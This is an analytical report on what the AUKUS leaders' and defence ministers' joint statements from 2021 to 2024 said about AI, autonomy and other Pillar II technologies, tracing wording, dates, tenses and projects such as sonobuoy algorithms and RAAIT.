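# What the AUKUS joint statements said about AI, autonomy and advanced military technology, 2021 to 2024

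## AUKUS, its two pillars and the official statements

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. President Joe Biden and Prime Ministers Scott Morrison and Boris Johnson announced it on 15 September 2021 in the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia* (2021). They presented it as a contribution to peace and stability in the Indo-Pacific region and promised to share more information and technology with one another. Broinowski notes in *AUKUS Pillar 2*, a briefing for the Australian Parliament, that AUKUS is not a formal military alliance.

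AUKUS still has three members, though other countries can take part in individual technology projects. In September 2024, the leaders' third-anniversary statement, *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese of Australia* (White House, 2024), said the partners were exploring work with Japan on autonomous vessels and consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea.

AUKUS has two pillars. Pillar I is the programme to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines armed only with non-nuclear weapons. Pillar II covers joint work on other military technology, officially called "advanced capabilities". The Australian Department of Defence currently lists six fields: quantum technology, advanced cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, autonomy and artificial intelligence (AI), and hypersonics (missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and defences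 against them).

Pillar I has one main product and a schedule. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Joint Leaders Statement On AUKUS* (March 2023), the leaders planned for American and British submarines to rotate through Australia from as early as 2027. The United States would sell Australia three Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, and the first Australian-built boat of a new joint design would follow in the early 2040s. Pillar II is a set of separate projects with no main product or comparable schedule.

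The White House fact sheet of April 2022 describes an early structure of nine working groups on submarines and eight on advanced capabilities, with steering groups for both and a group of senior officials above them. Each of the eight advanced capabilities groups covered one area of work. The House of Commons Library's *AUKUS pillar 2* (2023) records that the governments announced four of these areas in September 2021 (cyber, AI, quantum technologies and undersea capabilities) and the other four in April 2022 (hypersonics, electronic warfare, innovation and information sharing). Innovation and information sharing are ways of working more than technologies, and they are not on the current Australian list.

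### AI, autonomy and interoperability

The leaders and ministers never defined these three words in their statements, so the meaning has to come from use.

The AUKUS partners mostly used "AI" to mean software that sorts large amounts of sensor data, picks out possible targets and helps people decide faster. White House officials put AI and autonomy under one heading in the April 2022 fact sheet and gave them a shared purpose, "improving the speed and precision of decision-making processes". Autonomy, however, is the ability of a vehicle or system to carry out tasks without continuous human direction. A program that analyses sonar recordings for a human operator is AI with little autonomy, and an underwater vehicle can follow a pre-set course with very little AI.

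The statements often use "uncrewed" alongside "autonomous". "Uncrewed" means only that nobody is on board, so someone ashore may be steering the whole time. The statements do not specify how much of a task a system performs by itself.

Interoperability is the ability of the three forces to use their systems and data together. In 2021 the leaders applied the word to the future submarines as well as to the other technologies. By September 2024 the defence ministers were also using a more demanding term, "interchangeability". One example in the UK government's *AUKUS statement* (2024) is the P-8A, a maritime patrol aircraft that hunts submarines. Britain and the United States were fitting it to carry the Sting Ray torpedo as well as the Mk 54, so that crews could use either weapon. Interoperability can require much less, such as one country's computers being able to read another's sonar data.

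### The documents

A joint statement is a text that all three governments agree on and each publishes. It does not have the force of a treaty. Five joint statements make up the main record for 2021 to 2024.

| Date | Issuers | Place | Length | "Pillar II" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2021 | Leaders: Biden, Johnson, Morrison | None given in the text | About 410 words | Absent |
| 5 April 2022 | Leaders: Biden, Johnson, Morrison | None; followed a call | About 200 words | Absent |
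| 13 March 2023 | Leaders: Albanese, Biden, Sunak | Point Loma naval base, San Diego | About 630 words | Absent |
| 1 December 2023 | Defence ministers: Austin, Marles, Shapps | Defense Innovation Unit headquarters, California | About 2,000 words | Present |
| 8 April 2024 | Defence ministers: Austin, Marles, Shapps | None; no meeting | About 2,270 words | Present |

The blanks under "place" for April 2022 and April 2024 can be explained. RNZ's *UK, US, Australia agree to work on hypersonics under AUKUS pact* (2022) reported that the April 2022 agreement followed a call between the leaders. The April 2024 text came out between ministerial meetings. When the ministers met in London that September, they said they had last met in California in December 2023.

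The record also includes six other texts. The April 2022 fact sheet accompanied that month's very short leaders' statement and contains most of the detail. The leaders issued a statement for each anniversary: the UK government's *Joint Leaders Statement to Mark One Year of AUKUS* (2022) on 23 September 2022, the UK government's *Joint leader statement to mark the second anniversary of AUKUS* (2023) on 15 September 2023, and the third-anniversary statement on 17 September 2024. The defence ministers' meeting at the Pentagon on 7 December 2022 produced the UK government's *AUKUS Defence Ministerial Joint Statement* (2022), and their meeting at Greenwich in London on 26 September 2024 produced another statement.

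These eleven texts are a selection. On 22 March 2024 the ministers issued another statement, *AUKUS trilateral statement* (Australian Department of Defence, 2024), which opens with the submarine plan. There are also bilateral statements, for example from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's state visit to the United States in October 2023.

### Dates, spelling and where the copies are

The same statement often has two dates because Australian offices tend to use the local date, and eastern Australia is most of a day ahead of the United States. The White House's *Remarks by President Biden, Prime Minister Albanese of Australia, and Prime Minister* (2023) puts the start of the San Diego event at 1:44 p.m. on 13 March. It was then 7:44 a.m. on 14 March in Canberra, which is the date on the U.S. Embassy in Canberra's *AUKUS Joint Leaders' Statement* (2023). For the same reason, the launch statement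 is dated 16 September 2021 in PM Transcripts' *Joint Leaders Statement on AUKUS* (2021), and the California statement is dated 2 December in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement* (2023). But PM Transcripts' *Joint Leaders Statement to Mark the Third Anniversary of AUKUS* (2024) is dated 17 September, the same day as the American copy.

*AUKUS pillar 2* (Brooke-Holland, 2024), an updated briefing for British members of parliament, cites the California statement under both dates in nearby footnotes, so a reader could easily take it for two documents. A list in the same briefing mistakenly dates the AUKUS launch to April 2021 instead of September.

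Spelling varies because each government edits its own copy, and not always thoroughly. For April 2022, the UK government's *AUKUS Leaders' Level Statement* (2022) has "programme" and "defence", while PM Transcripts' *AUKUS Leaders' Level Statement* (2022) has "program" and the American "defense". The Australian copy of the launch statement mixes "endeavour" with "defense". The U.S. Department of Defense's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Joint Statement* (2024) contains the non-American spellings "finalised" and "licence-free", so perhaps officials from more than one country typed parts of it. The variation does not change the meaning. The British copy of the December 2022 statement and the U.S. Department of Defense's *AUKUS Defense Ministerial Joint Statement* differ in spelling and in the opening sentence, where the American copy has "today" and the British copy has the date. Keyword searches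 of the texts need both spellings.

The three governments now keep official copies of the statements in several places. The US Government Publishing Office has leaders' texts in its record of presidential documents, and the archived Biden White House website has others under a banner that reads "frozen in time". The Pentagon has moved older statements by ministers to a "historical collection" on its current website. The British government keeps its copies on its main website, where pages from the Johnson and Sunak years name the government that published them. Australia divides its copies among the prime minister's website, an archive of prime ministers' transcripts and the defence ministers' website.

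In the American record, the editors noted under both the 2021 and the 2024 leaders' statements that "an original was not available for verification", so it is worth checking the wording against a British or Australian copy. Security & Defence PLuS's *Joint statements and official documents*, a university collection, has dated printouts of pages that have since moved.

### Where the label "Pillar II" came from

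The work now called Pillar II began more than two years before it got that name. In September 2021 the leaders called the submarines "the first initiative under AUKUS" and the rest "further trilateral collaboration", which hardly suggests two equal halves. The White House fact sheet of April 2022 divided the work into "two related lines of effort", submarines and advanced capabilities. The word "pillar" does not appear in that fact sheet, the leaders' statement of the same day, the ministers' statement of December 2022, the San Diego statement, or the first and second anniversary statements.

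British politicians and researchers were using the term "pillar two" in 2023. In March, John Healey, the opposition's defence spokesman, asked a minister in the House of Commons for "an update on pillar two", as The New Daily (2023) reported. The House of Commons Library put "pillar 2" in the title of its briefing of 9 November 2023.

The defence ministers adopted the label three weeks later, in their statement of 1 December 2023, which is the first of the eleven texts to contain it. The statement defines the label in brackets, "For Advanced Capabilities (Pillar II)", and defines Pillar I the same way in the same paragraph. All three later texts also use the label. The leaders first used it in September 2024. There is no record of where the ministers got it, but by December 2023 it was in ordinary use in the UK Parliament.

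"Pillar II" is a name applied later to anything the governments announced before December 2023, and a search for the phrase misses seven of the eleven texts. The three governments write "Pillar II" in their statements, while both parliamentary libraries write "pillar 2".

### Joint statements as evidence

All three governments have to accept every sentence of a joint statement, so it is good evidence of which priorities they had agreed on and what they were willing to promise in public at the time. If a promise has a date, outsiders can later check whether it was kept. The statements are not legally binding. By contrast, the leaders wrote in September 2024 that the agreement on naval nuclear propulsion, which the three countries had signed in August, would make their non-proliferation commitments legally binding between them.

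Neither the leaders nor the defence ministers gave a budget for any Pillar II project in the eleven texts. The leaders did give large sums for submarines in the third-anniversary statement, including nearly £4 billion from Britain for the new design and US$17.5 billion for the American submarine industry.

Secrecy is a bigger difficulty. The ministers said in December 2023 that "many" advanced capability activities "remain classified", and in April 2024 they said the same of "much of this activity". A project's absence from a statement is therefore weak evidence that it does not exist. Brooke-Holland found that public information on progress "tends to be confined to joint statements", with some additions from press releases, so outsiders depend heavily on texts the governments write to present their own partnership.

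The statements are also a poor guide to equipment in service. When ministers write that the partners have deployed an algorithm, readers learn that some unit has it, but not how many aircraft run it or how well it performs. Readers need trial reports and outside assessments to find that out.

Within these limits, we can still find changes in the wording by comparing four things in each statement: what the governments name, what purpose they give for it, which verb tense they use, and whether they set a deadline. On quantum technology, for example, officials in April 2022 named a project, the AUKUS Quantum Arrangement, and said it would focus first on positioning, navigation and timing. They used the future tense ("will integrate") and promised trials "over the next three years", so by about spring 2025. In December 2023 the ministers again mentioned quantum technology, but didn't name the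 project. They gave a more exact purpose, which was to help forces cope where satellite navigation is degraded and to make submarines stealthier. They used the present tense ("are accelerating") and set no deadline. In the same statement, they did commit to dates for the deep space radar programme, with a first site in Western Australia in 2026 and all three sites by the end of the decade.

Verb tense in the statements needs the most careful reading. "Will" marks a plan, and "aim to" marks a less firm one. "Are integrating" could describe almost any stage between a first meeting and a nearly finished product. "Have demonstrated" implies at least one identifiable event, and "deployed" implies more progress than any of these.

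Counting how often a word appears is much less useful, because the April 2024 ministers' statement is about eleven times as long as the April 2022 leaders' statement. The San Diego announcement was about submarines, so the absence of AI from it does not show that the partners had lost interest. Short statements also have to be read together with their fact sheets. The April 2022 leaders' statement mentioned AI only in a list, and all the more specific material was in the accompanying fact sheet.

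## What the leaders' statements said about AI, 2021 to 2024

### September 2021: an item in a list

The launch statement by the leaders of Australia, the United States and Britain mentions AI once, near the end, in a sentence naming four areas for the partners' "initial efforts". The leaders gave one purpose for all four, to improve "joint capabilities and interoperability". They named no AI project, set no date and did not mention autonomy. They did set a deadline for the submarines, giving the partners 18 months to work out how Australia should acquire them.

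Sir Stephen Lovegrove, who was Britain's National Security Adviser until 2022, later gave a plain reason for the lack of detail. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he told members of parliament that the advanced capabilities in the 2021 announcement were "relatively immature ideas at the time". (He counted hypersonics among them, although the leaders only added that field in April 2022.)

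The word "initial" allowed for additions, and officials were discussing them within three months. According to the White House's *Readout of AUKUS Joint Steering Group Meetings* (2021), the steering group for advanced capabilities met at the Pentagon on 9 December 2021. Its members discussed technologies beyond the first four, without naming them publicly, and promised to finish a programme of work by early 2022.

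### April 2022: a purpose and a first task

In a statement on 5 April 2022, the leaders committed to "commence" cooperation on hypersonics, counter-hypersonics and electronic warfare (using, disrupting and protecting radio and radar signals). They also committed to "expand" information sharing and "deepen" cooperation on defence innovation. They mentioned AI only in listing their "existing efforts", and as in 2021 they used just the words "artificial intelligence".

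In the accompanying White House fact sheet, officials gave two reasons for wanting AI and autonomy to make decisions faster and more precise: to keep "a capability edge" and to "defend against AI-enabled threats". So they already expected opponents to use AI as well. The first task they set was to bring autonomous and AI-enabled systems into use sooner and make them more resilient "in contested environments", meaning places where an opponent is trying to interfere, for instance by jamming the radio link that an uncrewed vehicle depends on.

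In April 2022, undersea work had a named project and a date, but AI had neither. The AUKUS Undersea Robotics Autonomous Systems (AURAS) project was a joint effort on autonomous underwater vehicles, and officials planned its first trials for 2023. That month's firmest promise about autonomy therefore appears under the undersea heading, where a reader looking only for AI would miss it.

The leaders never used the name AURAS again. In a 2023 explainer, the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, found no public news of the project after the fact sheet. In *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*, a briefing for the US Congress, Nicastro (2024) recorded that the Pentagon announced a joint exercise with autonomous and semi-autonomous undersea systems in November 2023, but the briefing does not connect the exercise with AURAS. The partners may well have held the trials under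 another name.

### How four areas became eight, and then six

| Area | September 2021 | April 2022 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| AI | Listed | Listed; paired with autonomy in the fact sheet | Listed with autonomy |
| Quantum technologies | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Undersea capabilities | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Hypersonics and counter-hypersonics | Absent | Added | Listed |
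| Electronic warfare | Absent | Added | Listed |
| Information sharing | General aim of AUKUS | Added as an area | Supporting measure |
| Innovation | Absent | Added as an area | Supporting measure |

Two of the additions, innovation and information sharing, were not technologies. The innovation group was to help the three defence ministries learn from one another, for example about how to adopt commercial technology more quickly. The information-sharing group was to speed up the exchange of sensitive material, starting with whatever the other groups needed. Nicastro sorted the eight working groups into six "technological" and two "functional" groups. The Business Council of Australia's *Australia's AUKUS Pillar II Opportunity* calls innovation and information sharing "enablers".

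Within half a year, the leaders had cut their list to six technologies. Their first-anniversary statement (White House, 2022) moved information sharing and innovation into the sentence after the list, as ways "to support further progress". The current list in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Advanced Capabilities* follows the same division. However, the working groups on those two subjects did not close. Nicastro still counted eight active groups in May 2024, so a source that lists six technologies and a source that counts eight groups can both be right.

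The first-anniversary statement was the first leaders' statement, as distinct from a fact sheet, to contain the phrase "artificial intelligence and autonomy". The phrase was still only an entry in a list. The leaders reported "significant strides" across the six technologies but gave no examples.

### March 2023: no AI at San Diego

The San Diego statement that the Prime Minister of Australia published six months later does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", "autonomy" or "advanced capabilities". The closest reference comes after the submarine schedule, where the leaders promised "further trilateral collaboration that will strengthen our joint capabilities". They had used almost the same phrase in 2021 to introduce the list of four technologies. This time no list followed, and a reader who did not know the earlier text could easily take the sentence to be about submarines.

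The April 2022 leaders' statement contained little about AI, but its fact sheet gave more detail. The San Diego statement also contained little, and the UK Government's *Fact sheet* (2023) adds no detail on AI because it is entirely about submarines.

None of the three leaders mentioned AI in the speeches transcribed in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden, Prime Minister Albanese of Australia* (2023). Biden called the submarines the "first project" under AUKUS and "only the beginning". Albanese looked forward to "new breakthroughs in technology", and Sunak offered the submarine as the clearest example of the partners' technical strength. Officials had briefed reporters the day before, in a call transcribed in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the AUKUS Announcement* (2023). They discussed advanced capabilities only when a reporter asked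 whether limits on technology sharing could slow AUKUS down. One official replied that this work "spans a wide range" of technologies, but did not name any.

In *Statement by Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III on AUKUS Optimal*, the US Defense Secretary listed AI, hypersonics and maritime domain awareness (knowing what is happening at sea) among the capabilities the partners were working to deliver (Austin, 2023). He was writing for the United States alone, so the statement shows that AI was still on the agenda in Washington, but not that the partners had agreed on this wording.

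There are two obvious explanations for the omission. One is that the event was about submarines. The leaders were presenting the submarine plan, for which they had set an 18-month deadline in 2021, and officials on the press call pointed out that they had met it with two days to spare. An American submarine, the USS Missouri, was behind the speakers.

The other explanation is that the partners had little else to announce, and there is decent evidence for this too. According to the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*, the first AI and autonomy trial took place on 28 April, more than six weeks after San Diego. In May, Karlin (2023) wrote in Pentagon testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the partners had "identified several advanced capability opportunities", which sounds like planning. As late as 26 June, the White House's Indo-Pacific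 coordinator, Kurt Campbell, said "We have begun efforts associated with Pillar 2", as Fabey (2023) reported for the defence publication Janes.

The occasion explains the omission better than the shortage of results does. In September 2022 the leaders listed all six technologies when they had no results to report, and they could easily have repeated that sentence in San Diego. The lack of news probably played a smaller part, by leaving nobody with a strong reason to insist on a paragraph about AI.

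### September 2023 and September 2024: a demonstration, then a job

The Prime Minister of Australia's *Joint Leaders' Statement to mark the second anniversary of AUKUS* (2023) cited the partners' trial in the United Kingdom, "the first demonstration of AUKUS artificial intelligence and autonomous capabilities". The statement did not repeat the list of six fields and named only one of them, AI and autonomy.

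AI was probably this prominent in large part because the leaders had little progress to point to in other Pillar II technologies. The United States Studies Centre described the April trial as the first practical demonstration that the partners had publicly announced in any Pillar II technology. It found no announcements of progress on advanced cyber or electronic warfare, and no clear public deliverables on quantum technology.

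They did not explain what the partners had tested or what the forces would use it for. On the same day, US Defense Secretary Austin (2023) made a much larger claim in *Statement on Two-Year Anniversary of AUKUS*, writing that in demonstrating "the trilateral deployment" of AI-enabled equipment, the partners had "proved that AUKUS can deliver on combined advanced capabilities". A trial can show that three countries are able to run AI systems together on a test site, but it cannot prove delivery, which means that ordinary units have the systems and use them. Austin uses "deployment" here to cover equipment in a demonstration.

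The third-anniversary statement, released by the White House in September 2024, has the most specific sentence on AI in any of the leaders' texts. It said the partners were "deploying advanced Artificial Intelligence algorithms" to process data from sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft drop to listen for submarines. The aim was to help anti-submarine operators make "better decisions, faster". The defence ministers had announced this project earlier.

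The purpose in April 2022 was also to improve the speed and quality of decisions, but the leaders now tied it to a particular task and group of users. They did not mention defending against other countries' AI again, a purpose that appears only in the 2022 fact sheet. A separate sentence on autonomy said the partners "will conduct" tests as part of the Maritime Big Play, a series of exercises and experiments with uncrewed maritime systems. Another sentence, about "further strides", covered quantum technologies, cyber, hypersonics and electronic warfare together.

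The leaders' claim that they were deploying AI algorithms "across our shared military systems" was accurate only in a loose sense. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026), David Nockels, the official who leads Pillar II work in Australia, said the partners first put AI algorithms on an Australian P-8 during an exercise in July 2025, ten months after the leaders' statement.

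None of these texts limits what military AI may do. The 2024 sentence describes a human operator making the decisions in one project, but it does not require this in the others.

### Did the list grow too quickly?

Kieran Thompson, of the Australian advisory firm Dragoman, argued in an article for the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, that the governments should have made more progress on the first four areas before announcing others. He also suspected that they added innovation and information sharing partly so that legal reforms in the United States would count as progress under Pillar II. That is a guess about motives, and the information-sharing group also had a practical purpose, because the three countries cannot train software on one another's sonar recordings until their rules let them share them.

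The early budgets support his complaint about focus. The United States Studies Centre found that the Pentagon had requested US$25 million for five AUKUS innovation projects in its 2024 budget, including US$5 million for a shared AI development hub. Australia had set aside A$151.6 million over four years without saying how it would divide the money, and Britain had announced no funding specifically for Pillar II. Judging by the public figures, these are small sums for six technologies.

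Lovegrove, who reviewed AUKUS for the British prime minister in late 2024, reached a similar view and found "too many ideas in pillar 2 for my comfort". When the House of Commons Defence Committee asked him why progress had been slow, he blamed a failure to concentrate on a few properly funded projects. By November 2025 officials had cut the proposals to about four areas, which he could not name because he thought they were classified. The UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery say MPs* reports that Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, confirmed that the government had accepted Lovegrove's advice to choose a few "signature" projects.

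One argument for pursuing several technologies at once is that they mature at different speeds. *AUKUS Pillar Two*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described possible early gains in electronic warfare and in command and control, with benefits from AI expected later. Governments that backed only one field could wait years for a result, or never get one. Heidi Shyu, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, suggested a "portfolio approach" in August 2023.

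Nockels defended the record in 2026, saying that in 2025 alone the partners had flown hypersonic test vehicles, tested quantum clocks under different environmental conditions, and used uncrewed underwater vehicles on surveillance missions to protect seabed infrastructure. He runs the programme, and most of his examples are tests or exercises, which don't show that the forces have much new equipment. But the examples are evidence against the idea that a long list stopped all work.

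Thompson and Lovegrove disagree less than they seem to. Thompson accepted that all eight areas matter. Lovegrove said the technologies "should be pursued", but that some of them do not make good AUKUS projects. He wanted projects that are useful to all three countries, that all three can contribute to and will pay for, and that forces can use soon. The sonobuoy work fits these criteria well because all three countries fly the P-8, and Lovegrove named it as the area of most notable progress. "Artificial intelligence", as the leaders listed it in 2021, is far too broad to be such a project.

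The defence ministers announced the first signature project on 30 May 2026. It covers only payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with deliveries from 2027. But the Australian Department of Defence expects those payloads to be used for surveillance, strike, electronic warfare and anti-submarine work, so the project still draws on several of the fields in the leaders' list.

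## What the defence ministers' statements said about AI and autonomy, 2022 to 2024

### December 2022: autonomy without AI

The defence ministers eventually gave far more practical detail about AI than the leaders did, but their first statement, from a meeting of Lloyd Austin, Richard Marles and Ben Wallace at the Pentagon on 7 December 2022, did not mention it. In the U.S. Department of Defense text, the ministers endorsed using "each country's autonomous systems" to improve maritime domain awareness and approved plans to demonstrate several joint projects, including hypersonic and autonomous systems, "in the 2023-2024 timeframe and beyond".

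The words "and beyond" left the partners' target date open-ended. They didn't need the extra time for autonomy, because they held their first AI and autonomy trial within five months. Hypersonics took longer, and the first flight under the joint hypersonic test project took place in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence.

### December 2023: two AI projects

The statement of 1 December 2023 has the most detail on AI of the five main texts. The ministers listed twelve items under Pillar II, seven about technology and five about requirements, trade rules, investors and industry. Two of the technology items are AI projects, and two more are about uncrewed vehicles.

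The first AI project deals with sonobuoys. In the Australian Department of Defence copy, the ministers wrote that the partners "have demonstrated and will deploy" common AI algorithms to process data from all three countries' buoys. The algorithms would run on "multiple systems", including the P-8A, and allow "timely high-volume data analysis".

The software lets one country's aircraft use another country's buoys and helps the crew get through the recordings. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office had managed daily AUKUS work since October 2023, stressed the data sharing. Breaking Defense's *P-8 'trilateral algorithm' to hit field this year* (2024), which interviewed him, explains that this is sensitive even between close allies because sonobuoy data shows what a country can detect, where it has placed its buoys and which vessels it is following. The United States flies 120 P-8s, Australia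 12 and Britain nine, so the two smaller fleets have a lot to gain from American data.

The demonstration the ministers had in mind was probably one that Britain's defence laboratory announced later that month. The UK Government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* reports that algorithms Britain provided had recently processed data aboard American patrol aircraft for the first time. The work was still under way in January 2024, when C4ISRNET quoted Horowitz as saying that "our teams are working together on an algorithm" that all three countries could put on their P-8s.

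The second AI project is called Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies, or RAAIT. "Resilient" here means able to keep working while an opponent interferes. The ministers wrote that the partners "are delivering" algorithms and machine learning for protecting their own forces, for "precision targeting", and for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (collecting and interpreting information about an area or an opponent). They aimed to bring RAAIT into "national programs in 2024" and to adopt it rapidly on land and at sea.

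Precision targeting means locating a target accurately enough for a weapon to hit it. The ministers did not explain how much of that work the software would do, or who would approve an attack. Targeting was one of the main attractions for Australia. Marles said in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, San Francisco* (2023) that resilient AI "will give rise to resilient precision targeting". When a reporter asked about priorities, he began with strike weapons, because Australia is an island far from most other countries and needs long-range forces. He also called this kind of targeting "critically important".

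The two items on uncrewed vehicles do not mention AI. One announces a series of maritime exercises in which the three forces would operate uncrewed systems together, share the data and build a live picture of activity at sea. Austin told reporters that the series would begin in 2024.

The other item was undersea vehicles that a submarine launches and recovers through its torpedo tubes. The ministers wrote that the partners "are integrating" this ability on current submarines for purposes such as strike and reconnaissance. They did not call the vehicles autonomous, but radio hardly travels through seawater, so a vehicle without a cable to the submarine has to do a good deal by itself.

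### April 2024: a progress report without AI

The defence ministers issued their next statement on 8 April 2024, without a meeting beforehand. The UK Government's *AUKUS defence ministers joint statement* (2024) introduces it as an update on progress. The U.S. Department of Defense text does not contain the terms "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and the dated printout from Security & Defence PLuS has the same wording.

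The closest the ministers came was a sentence about "making strides" towards better maritime awareness through "networked autonomy, decision advantage, and enhanced strike". "Networked autonomy" presumably means uncrewed vehicles that exchange data. In California, Marles had explained "decision advantage" in terms of how long a decision takes and how good the information behind it is. AI can help with both, but so can other technology, such as better radios. Readers of the December statement can match these phrases to its maritime exercises, sonobuoy software and targeting work, but the ministers did not make the connection themselves.

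Much of the rest of the Pillar II text reports on the non-technical promises from December:

- **Investors:** the new Defense Investors Network had met on 28 February.
- **Industry:** a prize competition on electronic warfare had opened on 26 March, and a forum for companies would meet on 9 April, well inside its deadline of mid-2024.
- **Procurement:** the officials in charge of buying weapons had worked through three scenarios, on developing, producing and maintaining equipment together.
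- **Land forces:** army commanders had agreed to prepare a contribution to Pillar II, and the ministers supported work on long-range fires (artillery and missiles) during 2024.

In December 2023 the US Congress had opened a route to exempting Britain and Australia from its export controls. Australia had passed a matching law on 27 March, and Britain was still changing its licences. Together these changes would let "most defense items" move between the three countries without further permission. They affect AI projects as well as hardware, because the ministers had said in December that the rules covered "technology, data, and know-how".

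They did not mention the main obstacle, American arms export rules. WorldECR's *AUKUS partners report ‘progress’ in aligning export controls, but ITAR hurdle remains* (2024) reported that these rules still stood in the way, and that David Cameron, then Britain's foreign secretary, raised them in Washington the next day. Breaking Defense reported that the State Department missed a deadline that month to certify that British and Australian controls were comparable with American ones. By September the ministers could write that all three countries had "implemented momentous amendments", a clearer move from work in progress to a finished result than the statements showed for any AI project.

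The ministers turned last to new partners. They said they would weigh a country's technology, money, industrial strengths and ability to protect secrets, as well as the effect on regional stability. They named only Japan, with which they said they were "considering cooperation". A UK Government news story from the same day, *AUKUS partnership to consult with other nations including Japan*, includes AI and autonomy among the fields in which outside countries might take part. AI was therefore still part of Pillar II, although the ministers' statement did not mention it.

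The April statement did not mention an AI demonstration that the partners had held in March. The ministers described it in September, and the governments first published accounts of an AI targeting trial, almost certainly the same event, on 9 August. They have not officially explained the omission. Officials may have still been studying the results or clearing them for release, or the ministers may have wanted the statement to focus on industry and partners because the industry forum met the next day.

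### September 2024: targets for strike

The ministers met again in London on 26 September 2024, with John Healey now representing Britain. AI appears again in two items of the UK government's copy of their statement. One reports progress on the sonobuoy algorithms. The other contains the plainest description of AI targeting in any of the ministers' statements. The ministers wrote that in March the partners had shown they could quickly develop and deploy shared algorithms "to find and fix targets for strike". In military language, to "fix" a target is to establish its exact position.

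The maritime exercises now had a name, the Maritime Big Play, and a first large event. The ministers promised to bring together "approximately 30 systems across four domains" before the end of the year, and did so within a month. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II in action at Exercise Autonomous Warrior 2024* (2024), hundreds of military and industry staff operated 30 systems at Jervis Bay in New South Wales. The department also says that operators in Australia controlled vehicles off the American coast, and operators in the United States controlled vehicles off the Australian coast.

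A promise to hold an exercise like Maritime Big Play is easier to keep than a promise to put new software into service, because the partners can bring prototypes and equipment they already own and don't have to decide in advance whether to buy anything. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, said in U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Defense Official Statement on AUKUS Pillar 2 and Exercise Maritime Big Play* (2024) that the exercise was not "demonstration for demonstration's sake" and that the goal was to turn the technology into usable equipment quickly. Mortelmans also said that the exercise series used AI to extend the reach of the three forces, which the ministers had not mentioned in their item on the series.

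Maritime autonomy was also the first field that the partners opened to a country outside AUKUS. The ministers welcomed progress in "consultations" with Japan on making its maritime autonomous systems work with the partners' systems. An American official quoted in *AUKUS Collaboration Advancing Capabilities in Indo-Pacific Region, Austin Says* (Vergun, 2024) went further, saying Japan "will be working on" maritime autonomy. Japan was an observer at Jervis Bay the following month.

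The ministers wrote more cautiously about launching and recovering vehicles through torpedo tubes than they had in December. The partners were now "beginning to scale up" this work on British and American submarines, but were still "exploring opportunities" to work together on the sensors and payloads. Any ability to strike would depend on the payloads, which the partners had yet to settle.

The September statement also lists four military problems for Pillar II, which are long-range strike, air and missile defence, command and control, and logistics. None of the four descriptions mentions AI or autonomy, although the first calls for "integrated targeting". The ministers had started to organise the work by military need as well as by technology. If that continues, later statements will probably mention AI only as one part of a strike or command project, and keyword searches will find less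 of the AI work.

### Two commitments, by verb and date

| Statement | Sonobuoy algorithms | RAAIT | Torpedo-tube launch | Remark on secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Absent | Absent | Absent | None |
| December 2023 | "have demonstrated and will deploy" | "aim to integrate" in 2024 | "are integrating" | "many" activities classified |
| April 2024 | Absent | Absent | Absent | "much" activity classified |
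| September 2024 | "demonstrated and deployed"; plans to scale in 2025 | Not named; plans to "explore" introducing AI targeting tools "in the coming years" | "beginning to scale up" | None |

Judging by the public statements, the sonobuoy project went well. The ministers said they "will deploy" the algorithm but gave no date. In May 2024 Horowitz said it would be in the field before the end of the year. On 17 September the leaders wrote that they were deploying it, and nine days later the ministers described the deployment in the past tense.

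But "AUKUS partners demonstrated and deployed" would be true even if only one partner had deployed the algorithms, which seems to be what happened. They first flew on an Australian P-8A in July 2025. In June 2026 the British minister Luke Pollard said that they "are planned to be flown" on British aircraft "in the future", in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Boeing P-8* (2026). Only the American fleet, then, could have been using them in September 2024. This is not necessarily a broken promise, because Horowitz had warned that countries might not field joint projects on "the exact same timeline", but the statement does not make it clear. The ministers had also referred to "multiple systems" in December 2023, but now named only the P-8A, and they did not say how many aircraft the plan for 2025 covered.

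The commitment to integrate RAAIT technologies had become less firm by August 2024. In February, the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) said the ministers had announced that the technologies "would be integrated into national programs in 2024". The UK Government described the same announcement as an "intent to integrate", which is closer to what the ministers wrote. On 9 August, the UK Government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* gave a condition instead of a date, saying the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven".

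Seven weeks later the ministers did not name RAAIT, but they were almost certainly still writing about it. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) had reported in August that the latest RAAIT activity was part of Project Convergence, a large American-led experiment, where a team worked on AI models "to detect targets for simulated strike". That closely matches the March demonstration in the September statement.

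If so, in ten months the partners went from aiming to integrate the technology in 2024 to planning to "explore" its introduction "in the coming years". The weaker verb and later date suggest delay. American officials were also cautious that week about Pillar II as a whole. One told reporters that the timetable for inviting bids from industry was uncertain because "part of it requires three nations to commit funds", according to Breaking Defense's *New torpedoes for P-8s and Pillar II awards* (2024).

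There are three reasons why the wording does not prove a delay:

- A "national program" and an "operational unit" are different things. A country could put RAAIT software into a development programme in 2024 and give it to troops years later, and both statements would be accurate.
- RAAIT also covers force protection and surveillance, while the September sentence is only about targeting. Other parts of the project may have moved faster.
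- One of the three countries may have met the aim without announcing it, particularly if the programme was secret.

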